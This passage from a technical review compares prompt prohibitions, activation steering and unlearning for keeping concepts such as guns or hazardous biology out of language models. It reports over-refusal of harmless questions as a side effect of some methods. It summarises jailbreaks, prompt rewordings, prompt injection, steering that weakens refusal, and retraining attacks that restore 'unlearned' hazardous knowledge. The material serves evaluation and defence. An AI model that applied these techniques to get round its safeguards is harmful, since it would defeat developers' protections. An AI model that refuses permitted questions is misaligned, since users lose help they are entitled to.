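Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, compared steering with weight edits on a body of knowledge, the cybersecurity questions in WMDP. Their own weight edit, SSPU, is a variant of RMU that uses SAE features to choose the random target for the activations. It finds the features most active on cybersecurity text and those least active on it, and collects the directions of the second group in a matrix $U_\perp$. For a random vector $r$ and a chosen length $\gamma$, the target is

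$$\gamma\,\frac{U_\perp U_\perp^{\mathsf T} r}{\|U_\perp U_\perp^{\mathsf T} r\|}$$

so it is random but lies entirely among directions unrelated to cybersecurity. A penalty also discourages changes to the weights outside the directions of the cybersecurity features.

The team then rewrote each question in four ways. They presented it as a hypothetical case, gave the model a role to play, told it to ignore its earlier instructions, or put the question in a story. All four need only the ability to send text. The table gives accuracy for Gemma 2 2B, where guessing would score 25%:

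| Method | Original questions | Rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | Not tested |
| SAE steering | 29.9% | 33% to 42% |
| RMU | 27.1% | No more than about 28% on average |
| SSPU | 23.9% | 25% or less |

The RMU figure for rewritten questions is calculated from Wang and colleagues' statement that SSPU scored 2.83 points lower. Rewording brought back much of what steering had suppressed but made little difference to either weight edit. Some of the steered model's scores were higher than the unedited model's score on the original questions. The rewriting may have made some questions easier, and testing the unedited model on the new versions would have shown by how much.

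The comparison is stronger evidence about this version of steering than about steering in general. Wang and colleagues changed a single feature with a large fixed strength, and the model's scores on school mathematics and TruthfulQA fell to zero. Gated steering or a vector trained for the purpose might do better, although an attacker could try to word a question so that the gate misses it.

The original model also scored only 37.6%, about 13 points above guessing, so it had little knowledge to remove. Differences of two or three points between RMU and SSPU therefore matter less than they would for a model with more knowledge.

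### Rewording a question after unlearning

Some weight edits survive rewording better than others. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) made Llama 3.1 8B forget 5% of the invented authors in TOFU, then asked about them with rephrased questions. They measured *forget quality*, the p-value from a statistical comparison with a model never trained on those authors. Higher is better, and a value below 0.05 would usually count as a detectable difference.

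| Method | Original wording | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| TULIP | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| LUNAR (trains the model towards refusals) | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| NPO | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| RMU | 0.14 | 0.18 |

Each figure is an average of three runs, and some varied a lot between runs. With the original wording, the standard deviation was 0.17 for NPO's score and 0.41 for LUNAR's. The gap between TULIP and NPO is too large for this variation to explain, but the small rise for RMU is probably noise.

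An experiment on where an answer forms inside the model suggests why the methods differ. Kim and colleagues took one model that knew all the authors and one that had never seen the forgotten ones. The second model alone predicted 61% of the tokens in the forgotten answers, many of which are ordinary words anyone could guess. When the researchers copied a single activation from the first model into the second at a suitable layer, the second model predicted all of them. That activation must therefore have contained the complete answer, which the remaining layers only had to turn into words. The layer where this happened varied widely between tokens.

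TULIP uses this by finding, for each token of an answer to be forgotten, the earliest layer from which the logit lens consistently ranks that token as most likely. It then trains the activation there to have no component along the token's output direction. NPO instead lowers the probability of the answer as worded in the training set, so the model can still produce the same fact in other ways. Asked for the name of an author born in Karachi, the NPO model answered "HinaAmeen", which is the correct name without the space. The TULIP model gave the same wrong name as the model trained without data about the author.

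TULIP's advantage might be smaller for knowledge a model learned in its original training than for the new facts it was taught for TOFU. On hazardous biology questions, TULIP reduced Zephyr 7B's accuracy from 64.7% to 37.0%. That was lower than with the other methods compared, but still well above guessing.

### Prompts that bring back "unlearned" knowledge

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tried a wider range of rewordings on eight unlearning methods. They turned biology questions from WMDP into conversations and poems, translated them, removed or replaced technical terms, gave the model worked examples, and put irrelevant text before the question. None of these changes requires access to the weights, though the team knew which subject the developer had tried to remove.

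Across the rewordings, Zephyr 7B averaged about 30% after either RMU or ELM, the method that imitates a novice. The unedited model scored 66.5%. But one kind of irrelevant text raised the ELM model's score to 57.3%, restoring more than three quarters of the unedited model's advantage over guessing, which would score 25%. No other method showed a comparable recovery, and ELM was also vulnerable in the Mistral and Llama 3 models tested.

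Probes of the activations supported the result. After RMU, a simple classifier could extract no useful information about the correct answers, with or without the added text. After ELM, it could recover them again when the text was added. ELM had evidently left the knowledge in the weights and suppressed it only for inputs that resembled its training text. Jang and colleagues don't know why this text works, but suggest that the way the model splits it into tokens may disrupt the suppression.

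RMU was robust in these tests, but it also made the model less likely to answer in the required format. Only about 40% of the RMU model's replies were one of the four permitted letters, compared with 90% for ELM. Accuracy among those valid replies was about 40%, so the RMU model may have kept some knowledge that isn't visible in the 30% average. It is also possible that the valid replies came from the questions RMU affected least.

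Two less common methods, PB&J and representation rerouting, also withstood the rewordings and kept the model's general ability close to its original level. Four others, including gradient difference and TAR (which trains a model to resist later tampering), withstood them but lost some general ability. Their resistance is harder to interpret, since a model that is worse overall will also be worse at answering attack prompts.

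### Jailbreaks against edited models

A reworded exam question is a mild attack. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, used three stronger kinds on Llama 2 7B:

- In a *multi-turn* attack, a conversation leads up to the forbidden request by small steps.
- In a *prefilling* attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, which requires a service or a local copy that allows it.
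- In an *automated search*, software keeps revising the text around a request until the model answers. The version used here is called AutoDAN.

The forget set combined hazardous biology with other harmful requests, so the edits had to stop a type of behaviour as well as remove knowledge. The figures are the share of attacks that produced an answer the judge model considered harmful:

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Multi-turn | Prefilling (15 tokens) | Automated search |
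|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 24.2% | 38.2% | 17.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 20.5% | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| NPO | 21.9% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| NPO with a retain term | 32.6% | 40.0% | 10.2% |
| PRISM | 19.6% | 29.3% | 0.0% |

PRISM, Yan and colleagues' own method, trains a probe to recognise harmful text even after small changes to the activations. It then trains the model until the probe classifies the model's activations on the forget set as harmless. It also favours weights that can be altered slightly without much change in their effect on the forget set.

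Most of the edits stopped the automated attack almost entirely but did little against the multi-turn and prefilling attacks. A prefilled reply starts after the point where a model would normally decline, so an edit that works mainly by making the model refuse would give little protection. NPO with a retain term was more vulnerable than the unedited model to multi-turn and prefilling attacks, perhaps because the retain term preserved more of the model's willingness to answer. With PRISM, the refusal rate on XSTest, which measures unnecessary refusals, rose from an already high 87.8% to 100%, so a children's chatbot edited this way would resist many jailbreaks but refuse too many harmless questions to be of much use.

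### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers can also make prohibitions harder to override by using a model with an *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks the provider's policies first, then the developer's system prompt, then the user's messages, and finally text from web pages or other tools. Wu and colleagues simply placed their prohibitions in front of the user's request, which gives a model little reason to put the developer's words above the user's. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes ordinary instruction following, which is whether a model does as it is told, from the hierarchy, which determines which instruction the model follows when two conflict. If a child writes "my teacher says you can talk about guns now", a model with a reliable hierarchy would keep to the developer's prohibition.

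Wallace and colleagues proposed training for this in 2024, and trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between instructions at three levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels and treats violations of higher-level instructions as more serious. Its method resolved conflicts more accurately than standard DPO, with far fewer additional refusals of harmless requests.

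The most relevant result for prohibitions comes from *IH-Challenge* (2026), which trained GPT-5-Mini on instruction conflicts that a program could grade. In tests, the trained model was better than the original at following system-prompt rules against categories of content such as harassment or personal data. It was also more resistant to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output, even without new warnings in the system prompt. Extra warnings that had helped the original model helped the trained one less, and some made it less robust, so developers have reason to retest old defensive wording when they change models.

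Models still don't apply this ranking reliably. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can internally give a user's request too much weight even when a higher-priority instruction conflicts with it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) adds that failures are harder to study in realistic conversations, where many turns may separate a rule from the message that conflicts with it. Bigelow and colleagues' formula would also predict failures in such conversations if the turns in between supply evidence for the forbidden behaviour. In the formula's terms, hierarchy training might give a prohibition more weight or give the user's examples less. Reducing the weight of each example would help more against a very long prompt, because enough examples would eventually outweigh a fixed increase in the prohibition's weight.

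### Whether any study compares all three

No published study seems to test a prohibition, steering and a weight edit on the same concepts with the same attacks. Steering beat prohibitions in Wu and colleagues' attack and weight edits beat steering in Wang and colleagues' test, but these results don't give a ranking of all three methods because the two versions of steering have little in common. Wu and colleagues trained a vector for each behaviour and scored the text that the model wrote, while Wang and colleagues adjusted one existing feature and scored multiple-choice answers about cybersecurity. It is also unclear how anyone would make a model unlearn something like writing in capital letters without harming its ability to read them.

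A topic such as guns would allow a fairer test, because all three methods can be used to try to suppress it. The test would need the same model and the same limit on damage to harmless conversations for all three, and an attacker who can adapt to the defence. Most of the attacks in these studies were fixed in advance, which can badly understate how much a model leaks, as Gupta and colleagues found on the TOFU benchmark.

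## What else each method changes

A method can keep guns out of a chatbot's replies and still make the chatbot repetitive, easier to jailbreak or unable to explain what a starting pistol is for. General benchmarks miss much of this damage, so a developer has to test for each kind separately.

### Fluency and task quality

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compares prompting, fine-tuning and three steering methods, both for adding a concept and for removing one. The comparison covers four models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests.

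In the removal test, the concept was a behaviour, toxic language. The steering methods used 356 very toxic sentences and 379 harmless ones. Fine-tuning used 455 toxic openings with harmless continuations, to teach the model not to answer hostility with more hostility. For prompting, the team drew at random from ten instructions, some asking for kind and thoughtful text and others listing things to avoid, such as racism. Each model then responded to prompts written to provoke toxicity, and a judge model rated the responses from 0 to 2. On a sample of 200, the judge and a human gave the same rating 172 times and never differed by more than one point.

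All three steering methods removed toxicity better than prompting or fine-tuning did, often by a wide margin, but prompting and fine-tuning were better at adding a concept. Toxicity is closer to a style than to a subject, so the result may not carry over to a topic such as guns. In Wu and colleagues' tests too, steering worked better than prohibitions for rules about form but not for ordinary concepts. The toxicity result also provides little evidence about unlearning, because the fine-tuning was meant to teach better replies, not to erase anything.

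Steering had much less effect on instruction-tuned models, which is a problem because chatbots are built on them. When Macocco and colleagues tried to add a concept to these models, most steered responses were indistinguishable from unsteered ones. Steering usually reduced toxicity at least a little, though less in larger models. The weaker effect may depend partly on how the vector was made, since Bao and colleagues had more success steering instruction-tuned models with trained vectors.

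When steering succeeded in adding a concept, the writing got worse. A model steered towards carrots repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". The fluency scores come from the task of adding a concept, so it is less clear how much fluency the models lost when steering removed toxicity.

Perplexity, the usual automatic check, would have missed this problem because it had no correlation with the judge's fluency ratings. Lower perplexity is supposed to mean better text, but a string of repeated carrots scored 4.3, while the sensible question "What is the sound of the carrot?" scored 50.3. A simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with the ratings. A 10-word sentence with 6 different words has a ratio of 0.6, and writing it twice halves the ratio to 0.3. A developer can calculate this for every response with very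 little computation, though it won't catch subtler damage.

Fluent text can still contain worse answers. Bao and colleagues measured accuracy on short versions of MMLU (academic) and GSM8K (mathematics) while prompts or trained vectors added unrelated concepts:

| Model and test | Unmodified | Prompt | Vector on every token | Vector on four prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, academic | 54.0% | 53.7% | 37.8% | 51.3% |
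| Gemma 2 2B, mathematics | 79.0% | 61.0% | 5.6% | 50.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, academic | 74.0% | 62.1% | 41.3% | 56.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 93.0% | 88.6% | 4.2% | 66.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, academic | 74.0% | 63.8% | 39.2% | 59.2% |

Mathematics probably suffers most because one wrong step ruins the answer, and a vector applied to every token can disturb every step. Making a model mention something unrelated, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in a calculation should also disturb it more than keeping guns out would. The table is therefore better evidence about where to steer than about how much damage suppression would do.

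A developer can reduce this damage by steering fewer tokens, using a lower strength or adding a gate. The first two may let more of the concept into the model's outputs. A gate leaves most conversations unsteered, and Turani and colleagues' smallest model was useless without one.

### Jailbreaks and false refusals

A steering vector for one trait can also change how readily a model refuses harmful requests. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They made vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate, and added each one at several strengths. They then gave the models harmful requests, either alone or with one of two simple jailbreaks. One jailbreak forbade apologies and refusals, and the other made the model begin its reply with a set sentence.

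Without a jailbreak, steering usually changed the share of harmful requests that succeeded by less than 15 percentage points. With a jailbreak, the change often exceeded 30 points and ranged from a fall of 50 to a rise of 57. In Qwen 14B, a vector for "self-awareness" raised the success rate from 4% to 42% without a jailbreak, and the rate reached 80% with one.

The effect was hard to guess from the name of the trait. Steering towards coordination with other AI systems, for example, made the models harder to jailbreak. The self-awareness vector made refusals of harmless requests rarer, while a vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights made them much more common.

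Li and colleagues traced these effects to overlap with the refusal direction. For each vector, they calculated its cosine similarity to that direction and how fast jailbreak success rose with steering strength. In every model except the smallest, vectors that pointed against the refusal direction raised jailbreak success and vectors that pointed along it lowered success. To test whether the overlap was the cause, they ablated the refusal direction from each steering vector before adding it, and left the model's own activations alone. The table shows the results for the jailbreak that sets the reply's first sentence. The last two columns give the average size of the change in success rate, up or down, over all traits and strengths:

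| Model | Correlation between overlap and effect | Average change, original vectors | Average change, overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 0.15 | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.93 | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Gemma 7B | −0.93 | 5.6 points | 4.7 points |
| Qwen 7B | −0.92 | 13.5 points | 11.2 points |
| Qwen 14B | −0.95 | 20.6 points | 17.4 points |
| Qwen 32B | −0.94 | 12.7 points | 10.2 points |

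Overlap predicts the effect very well, but removing it typically reduced the effect by only 15% to 25%. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, and that later layers may restore what the edit removed. Overlap may also partly reflect something else the vectors have in common.

Subtracting a gun vector from the activations of a children's chatbot could weaken its refusals on every subject. Texts about guns probably share features with the requests that models refuse, so the vector may point partly along the refusal direction. This is a prediction, since the audit covered traits rather than topics. A developer can check it by calculating the overlap between the two directions and running the same jailbreaks and harmless requests with steering on and off.

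A steering vector can have the opposite of its intended effect. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, added vectors meant to strengthen refusal. Qwen 2.5 7B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 78% to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 62% to between 24% and 52%.

They blame a small part of each vector that lies along unusually sensitive directions, where a tiny change has a large and erratic effect on the output. To find these directions, they calculate how sharply a measure of the model's behaviour curves as the vector changes. They then subtract the vector's components along the 15 most sensitive directions, $e_1,\dots,e_{15}$:

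$$v_{\text{clean}}=v-\sum_{i=1}^{15}(v\cdot e_i)\,e_i$$

If these components make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the vector's squared length, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$. The share was between 1% and 5%, so the similarity was at least about 0.97. Yet refusal rose to between 88% and 98% in Qwen and between 74% and 76% in Llama, above the rates without steering. Each rate was measured on 50 responses. Each original vector came from only 20 pairs of examples, so a larger set might have prevented some of the problem.

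### Knowledge near the concept

Weight edits tend to damage knowledge close to the concept. PISCES, for instance, reduced Gemma's accuracy on topics similar to guns by more than a third. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) explains why with a model simple enough to solve exactly, a linear regression that predicts $w\cdot x$ from an input $x$.

To forget an example $x_f$, gradient ascent moves the weights $w$ some distance $s$ along $x_f$. The prediction for a retained example $x_q$ then changes by $s\,(x_f\cdot x_q)$. If that prediction was correct before, its squared error is now

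$$s^2\,(x_f\cdot x_q)^2$$

The damage therefore grows with the square of the overlap. A retained example with an overlap of 0.6 takes four times as much damage as one with an overlap of 0.3, and an example at right angles to $x_f$ takes none.

The pattern is similar in language models, though they are far more complicated. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that the retained examples whose activations were closest to those of the forget set lost the most. *GONE* (2026) reports a 10% gap in the probability of correct answers between the quarter of retained facts most like the forgotten ones and the quarter least like them.

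In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how far the damage spreads. They took 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions, ranked Wikipedia articles by similarity to each topic, and had a language model write 352,961 multiple-choice questions about those articles. For influenza B, the closest articles cover other kinds of influenza. Herd immunity is a few hundred places down the list, and articles beyond about the 500th place are unrelated.

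They then tested eight unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B. In all eight, accuracy fell most on topics near the target and less on distant ones, but the shape of this curve depended on the method. After ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance, while gradient difference and TAR caused steep losses that persisted on distant topics. ELM's curve was almost the same in four model families, so a developer can learn something about a method from tests on another model.

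After unlearning, the models did much better on questions about the topics closest to the hazardous material than on the original WMDP questions. This suggests that unlearning had suppressed answers to particular questions more than knowledge of the subject. Some of the gap may arise because WMDP's questions are more specialised than questions written from an encyclopedia. But a method can evidently leave knowledge closely related to the hazardous material largely intact while damaging knowledge of harmless, more distant topics.

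*How Hard Can It Be* (2026) derives a condition under which no small change to the weights can make a model forget enough while preserving the knowledge it is meant to keep. A developer can check this condition before unlearning and, if it holds, settle for less forgetting or accept some loss of that other knowledge.

The rest depends on choices the developer makes:

- **The retain set.** *What Should LLMs Forget* proposes sampling retained examples more often the closer they are to the forget set, and *GONE* adds a term that anchors the facts most at risk. This should suit water pistols, which teach a model little about rifles. It suits hazardous biology less well, since similar text can teach the hazardous material again.
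- **How much of the network to train.** The evidence here comes from image classifiers. In *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization* (2026), forgetting tigers cut accuracy on lions by 75%. Damage followed similarity less closely when training changed only the output layers (a correlation of 0.52) than when it also changed the last full layer of the shared network (0.76).
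- **When to stop.** Rinberg and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as RMU training went on, whereas with ELM it dropped early and then partly recovered. A developer should save several versions during training and test each at several distances from the concept.

With PISCES, choosing fewer features that match the concept more closely serves the same purpose.

### Forgotten words in harmless questions

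An unlearned model can also fail on a question unrelated to the concept just because it contains a forgotten word. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, using models that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They replaced one wrong answer in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes Covid-19 and a frequent term in the forget set. In most subjects an irrelevant virus should be easy to rule out, so the change should, if anything, make a question easier.

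Zephyr 7B's accuracy averaged 23.3% below the original model's after RMU and two related methods, and 43.3% below after six variants of NPO and DPO. The drop depended heavily on the retain term. It was 27.8% for one version of NPO and 50.9% for another with a different retain term.

A model trained with RMU can learn to produce the method's meaningless activation for individual words from the forget set, wherever they occur. That activation then disturbs the answer, even when the rest of the question is about history or law. Dang and colleagues compare this to a *backdoor*, a hidden weakness that an attacker plants during training so that a chosen trigger makes the model misbehave.

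Ordinary benchmarks barely detect the problem, because few of their questions contain forgotten terms. Zephyr scored 63.9% on HellaSwag before RMU and 63.7% after. To find the problem, a developer has to put forgotten terms into harmless questions. For a model that has unlearned guns, these could be about glue guns, starting pistols or the phrase "jumping the gun".

Accuracy on the altered questions tended to fall as the team increased RMU's strength by raising its target length $c$. RMU needs a larger $c$ to work at later layers, so using an earlier layer is safer for accuracy on these questions.

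Their remedy, random noise augmentation, changes the retain term by adding a little random noise during training to the activations that the model must reproduce on retained text. This makes the model less sensitive to small disturbances. It recovered an average of 66.3% of the lost accuracy for RMU and its relatives and 51.7% for the NPO and DPO variants, usually changing scores on other benchmarks by less than one point. For RMU itself, it recovered only 34.2%, and too much noise made matters worse. The knowledge is also still in the model, since the noise only blurs the trigger.

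### Side effects of a prohibition

A prohibition doesn't change the weights, but the model processes it with every request, including unrelated ones, and this can hurt performance. Llama 2 7B's HellaSwag score collapsed when the prompt banned Harry Potter, and Bao and colleagues' results suggest that added instructions can somewhat reduce accuracy even in larger models.

Over-avoidance is harder to spot in a general test. A chatbot told not to discuss guns may also refuse to discuss water pistols or the First World War, and a benchmark with no such questions will not show this. The test set should include harmless questions close to the banned topic, and a person should read the refusals. Narrower wording in the instruction helps, as does an exception like the one OpenAI wrote to allow relevant mentions of creatures.

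The model may also disclose the prohibition, as Wu and colleagues saw when they placed it after the user's message. A determined user then knows what to try to elicit. If the developer wants to keep a word out entirely, disclosure can also break the rule, because "I'm not allowed to talk about guns" contains the word "guns". The developer can test for disclosure by asking the model what its rules are, and can reduce it by giving the model a neutral reply to use.

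A gate works for prohibitions too, as Thaker and colleagues' input filter showed when it prevented most of the loss on MMLU.

### Running costs

A prohibition in the prompt adds computation to every request. A transformer performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a 50-token prohibition takes about $2.6\times10^{11}$ operations in Gemma 2 2B, which has 2.6 billion parameters. Serving software can avoid most of this by storing and reusing its intermediate results for a fixed opening text, but only if the prohibition comes before the user's message. If the prohibition comes after the message, a placement that helped against many-shot jailbreaks, the model has to process it again each time.

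Steering adds very little arithmetic. Ablation takes about four operations for each number in an activation. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers per activation and 32 layers, so ablating once in every layer takes about half a million operations per token, or 0.003% of the 16 billion that the model already performs. Bao and colleagues report that steering only four prompt tokens makes this overhead 37 times smaller, but it was already small. The software that interrupts the model to change its activations may well cause more delay than the arithmetic does.

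Gates require more computation. An SAE encoder with 16,000 features would add about 1.4% to Gemma 2 2B's computation if it ran on every token. Turani and colleagues' separate encoder requires less, with 0.3% as many parameters as a 7-billion-parameter model.

Most of the work of steering comes before deployment. To choose the strength of an ordinary trained vector, the developer has to sample hundreds of responses, and repeat this for every concept. Bao and colleagues avoid this search by training the strength together with the direction, which leaves only some settings to tune once for each layer of a model. Azizi and colleagues' cleaning step takes less than two minutes per layer on one graphics processor and adds no computation to later requests.

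A weight edit also takes extra compute only once. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that RMU takes $2.8\times10^{15}$ operations for Gemma, about as many as the model would need to read the 50-token prohibition 11,000 times. They tried 100 combinations of settings, which raises the total to the equivalent of reading the prohibition in 1.1 million requests. A popular chatbot could receive that many in a day. After that, the edited model takes no more compute to run than the original, however many concepts the developer has removed.

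Testing an edit thoroughly can take more computation than making it. At 100 tokens per question, running all of RippleBench once on Gemma would take about 65 times as much as one RMU edit, so most developers would test on a sample of the questions.

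## Whether the concept can be recovered

Instructions and activation steering leave the concept in the weights, so anyone who controls the prompt or the running code can recover it by removing the instruction or the steering step. Recovery is therefore mainly in question for weight edits, where it depends on whether the edit deletes the knowledge or only hides it.

### Prompts against further training

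Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B, then attacked the resulting models. Five kinds of attack changed only the text of the prompt. Six others tampered with the model by disturbing its activations, deleting some of its weights or training it further. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions, where guessing would score 25%. The last column gives a rating, from 0 to 1, of the model's long answers before any attack.

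| Method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
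| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

RepNoise trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text resemble random noise. Representation rerouting makes those activations perpendicular to their original direction, and PB&J projects out the parts that matter most for the hazardous material.

The best prompt attack raised accuracy by at most 14 points. Tampering brought accuracy back to at least 57% for every model except the TAR model, and the ELM model matched the original. Further training was especially effective. A single step of training on harmless biology text raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Che and colleagues describe their training runs as using at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but their appendix lists 400 examples and 25 to 50 steps for four of the nine runs. This discrepancy doesn't affect the single-step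 result.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) restored most of the supposedly erased knowledge with little intervention.

Retraining also gave an approximate upper bound on what users could extract with text alone. The comparison covered 65 models, including several checkpoints from each method. In 64 of them, the better of two kinds of retraining recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own prompt attacks, which it kept secret from the researchers who had done the unlearning. Retraining recovered at least as much as those attacks in 60 of the 65 models.

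### Training against a simulated attacker

TAR held out because its designers trained it for this. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that has already been through ordinary unlearning. In each round of training, they let a simulated attacker fine-tune the model on hazardous text and measure how well the attack worked. They then change the weights from before the attack so that the same attack would work less well. Training minimises

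$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after an attack, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for the importance of each term. The second term preserves the model's predictions and activations on harmless text. Calculating exactly how a change in $\theta$ would alter the result of a whole attack is expensive. TAR approximates it by calculating the gradient at the attacked weights and applying it to the original ones.

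The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ was crucial. Tamirisa and colleagues had more success rewarding *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over many tokens, than maximizing the attacker's prediction error. Rewarding entropy eventually blocked the attacker at every step. When they maximized the error instead, it rose sharply during the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker soon recovered.

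In tests against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, TAR could withstand hundreds of fine-tuning steps. It is meant to stop only attackers who spend far less on computing than the model originally cost to train, since anyone who could afford the original training could train an unrestricted model from scratch.

In Che and colleagues' tests, only one of nine retraining attacks raised the TAR model's accuracy by more than 10 points, though their summary table puts the largest rise at 8. But the model could barely write, and its score for long answers fell from 0.78 to 0.12. Its score on MMLU, a broad academic test, fell only from 64% to 54%. Tamirisa and colleagues had used MMLU to measure general ability when they removed knowledge, and a multiple-choice test can easily miss a loss of fluency. Che and colleagues consider the robustness unremarkable in a model this damaged.

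Later tests also found gaps in TAR's protection. Deeb and Roger note that it is vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added weights. Qi and colleagues found that its resistance over 1,000 steps varied with the order of the training data. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), which studied harmful requests rather than erased knowledge, found TAR more resistant than the alternative tested, but attacks still succeeded up to 62% of the time.

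### Recovery or ordinary learning?

Fast recovery doesn't by itself prove that the knowledge was still there. Further training can teach a model facts it never knew, and a model that has kept most of its knowledge of biology might learn the missing part quickly even if an edit had deleted it. Łucki and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent relearning, but argue that it happens disproportionately fast in unlearned models. Deeb and Roger object that speed is hard to interpret without a baseline, because nobody knows how many steps a model would need if the knowledge were gone.

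They begin with a definition of deletion. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and the training data had reflected this. If unlearning deletes the date, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols,

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The quantity $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another.

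Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger retrain the model on some of the erased facts and then test it on other, unrelated erased facts. The two groups have only the removal procedure in common. If that procedure only hid the facts, retraining on one group can make both accessible again. If it deleted them, the model can relearn the first group but still has to guess at the second.

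One study tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU and training on all the wrong options for each question. Each run then retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. When the facts came from the model's original training and unlearning had lowered its accuracy on other material by no more than 5%, the model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that an unedited model reached after the same retraining. Retraining brought most of the facts back even after stronger unlearning with RMU had reduced accuracy on the retained material to 25%.

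Two controls support this interpretation. In one, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birthdays and ran the same retraining on a model that had never been trained on any of them. Its accuracy on the birthdays left out of the retraining was at most 31.2%, with a margin of error of up to about 5.5 percentage points. That is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so ordinary learning contributed very little.

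The other control used facts that were certain to be hidden. The researchers taught a model another set of birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then trained only the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays, so the first half still held all of them. Accuracy on the "forgotten" birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on the ones to be kept was 82%. Retraining quickly brought the forgotten ones back to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden facts even when they are hidden person by person.

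The test also shows what deletion might look like. When the team taught birthdays to an ordinary model and then removed them with gradient difference or by training on wrong answers, the recovery rate stayed below 35%. Accuracy must also have been below 35%, close to that of the model that was never taught the birthdays. RMU, however, left even these birthdays recoverable.

The test has some weaknesses. The control for ordinary learning used invented birthdays, while the 88% figure comes from real facts, and it is harder to ensure that those are independent of each other. A low recovery rate also doesn't prove deletion, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that recovering one would not recover the others. Finally, the test works only for separate facts, and a skill such as programming can't be split into pieces that reveal nothing about each other.

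After a single training step on harmless biology text, a model in Che and colleagues' experiments regained most of what it had lost about hazardous biology. One step on that text is very unlikely to have taught the model so much, which also suggests that the knowledge was still in its weights.

### How a model can hide a fact

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked inside unlearned models for an explanation. For each number $h_i$ in the model's internal activations, they estimated its contribution to the probability of the forgotten answer $y$:

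$$A_i=h_i\,\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

The number makes the answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if $A_i$ is negative. If unlearning deletes a fact, the positive contributions should shrink. In most of the models, the negative contributions grew far more than the positive ones shrank.

To illustrate roughly, suppose that positive contributions of 6 and negative ones of 1 favour "Hedwig" by 5. Deletion would reduce the positive contributions to 1, while hiding would leave them at 6 and add 5 to the negative ones. Both bring the total to zero, so a user can't see any difference. But if later training happens to halve the added part, the hidden version favours "Hedwig" by 2.5 again, while the deleted version stays at zero because it has no added part to weaken.

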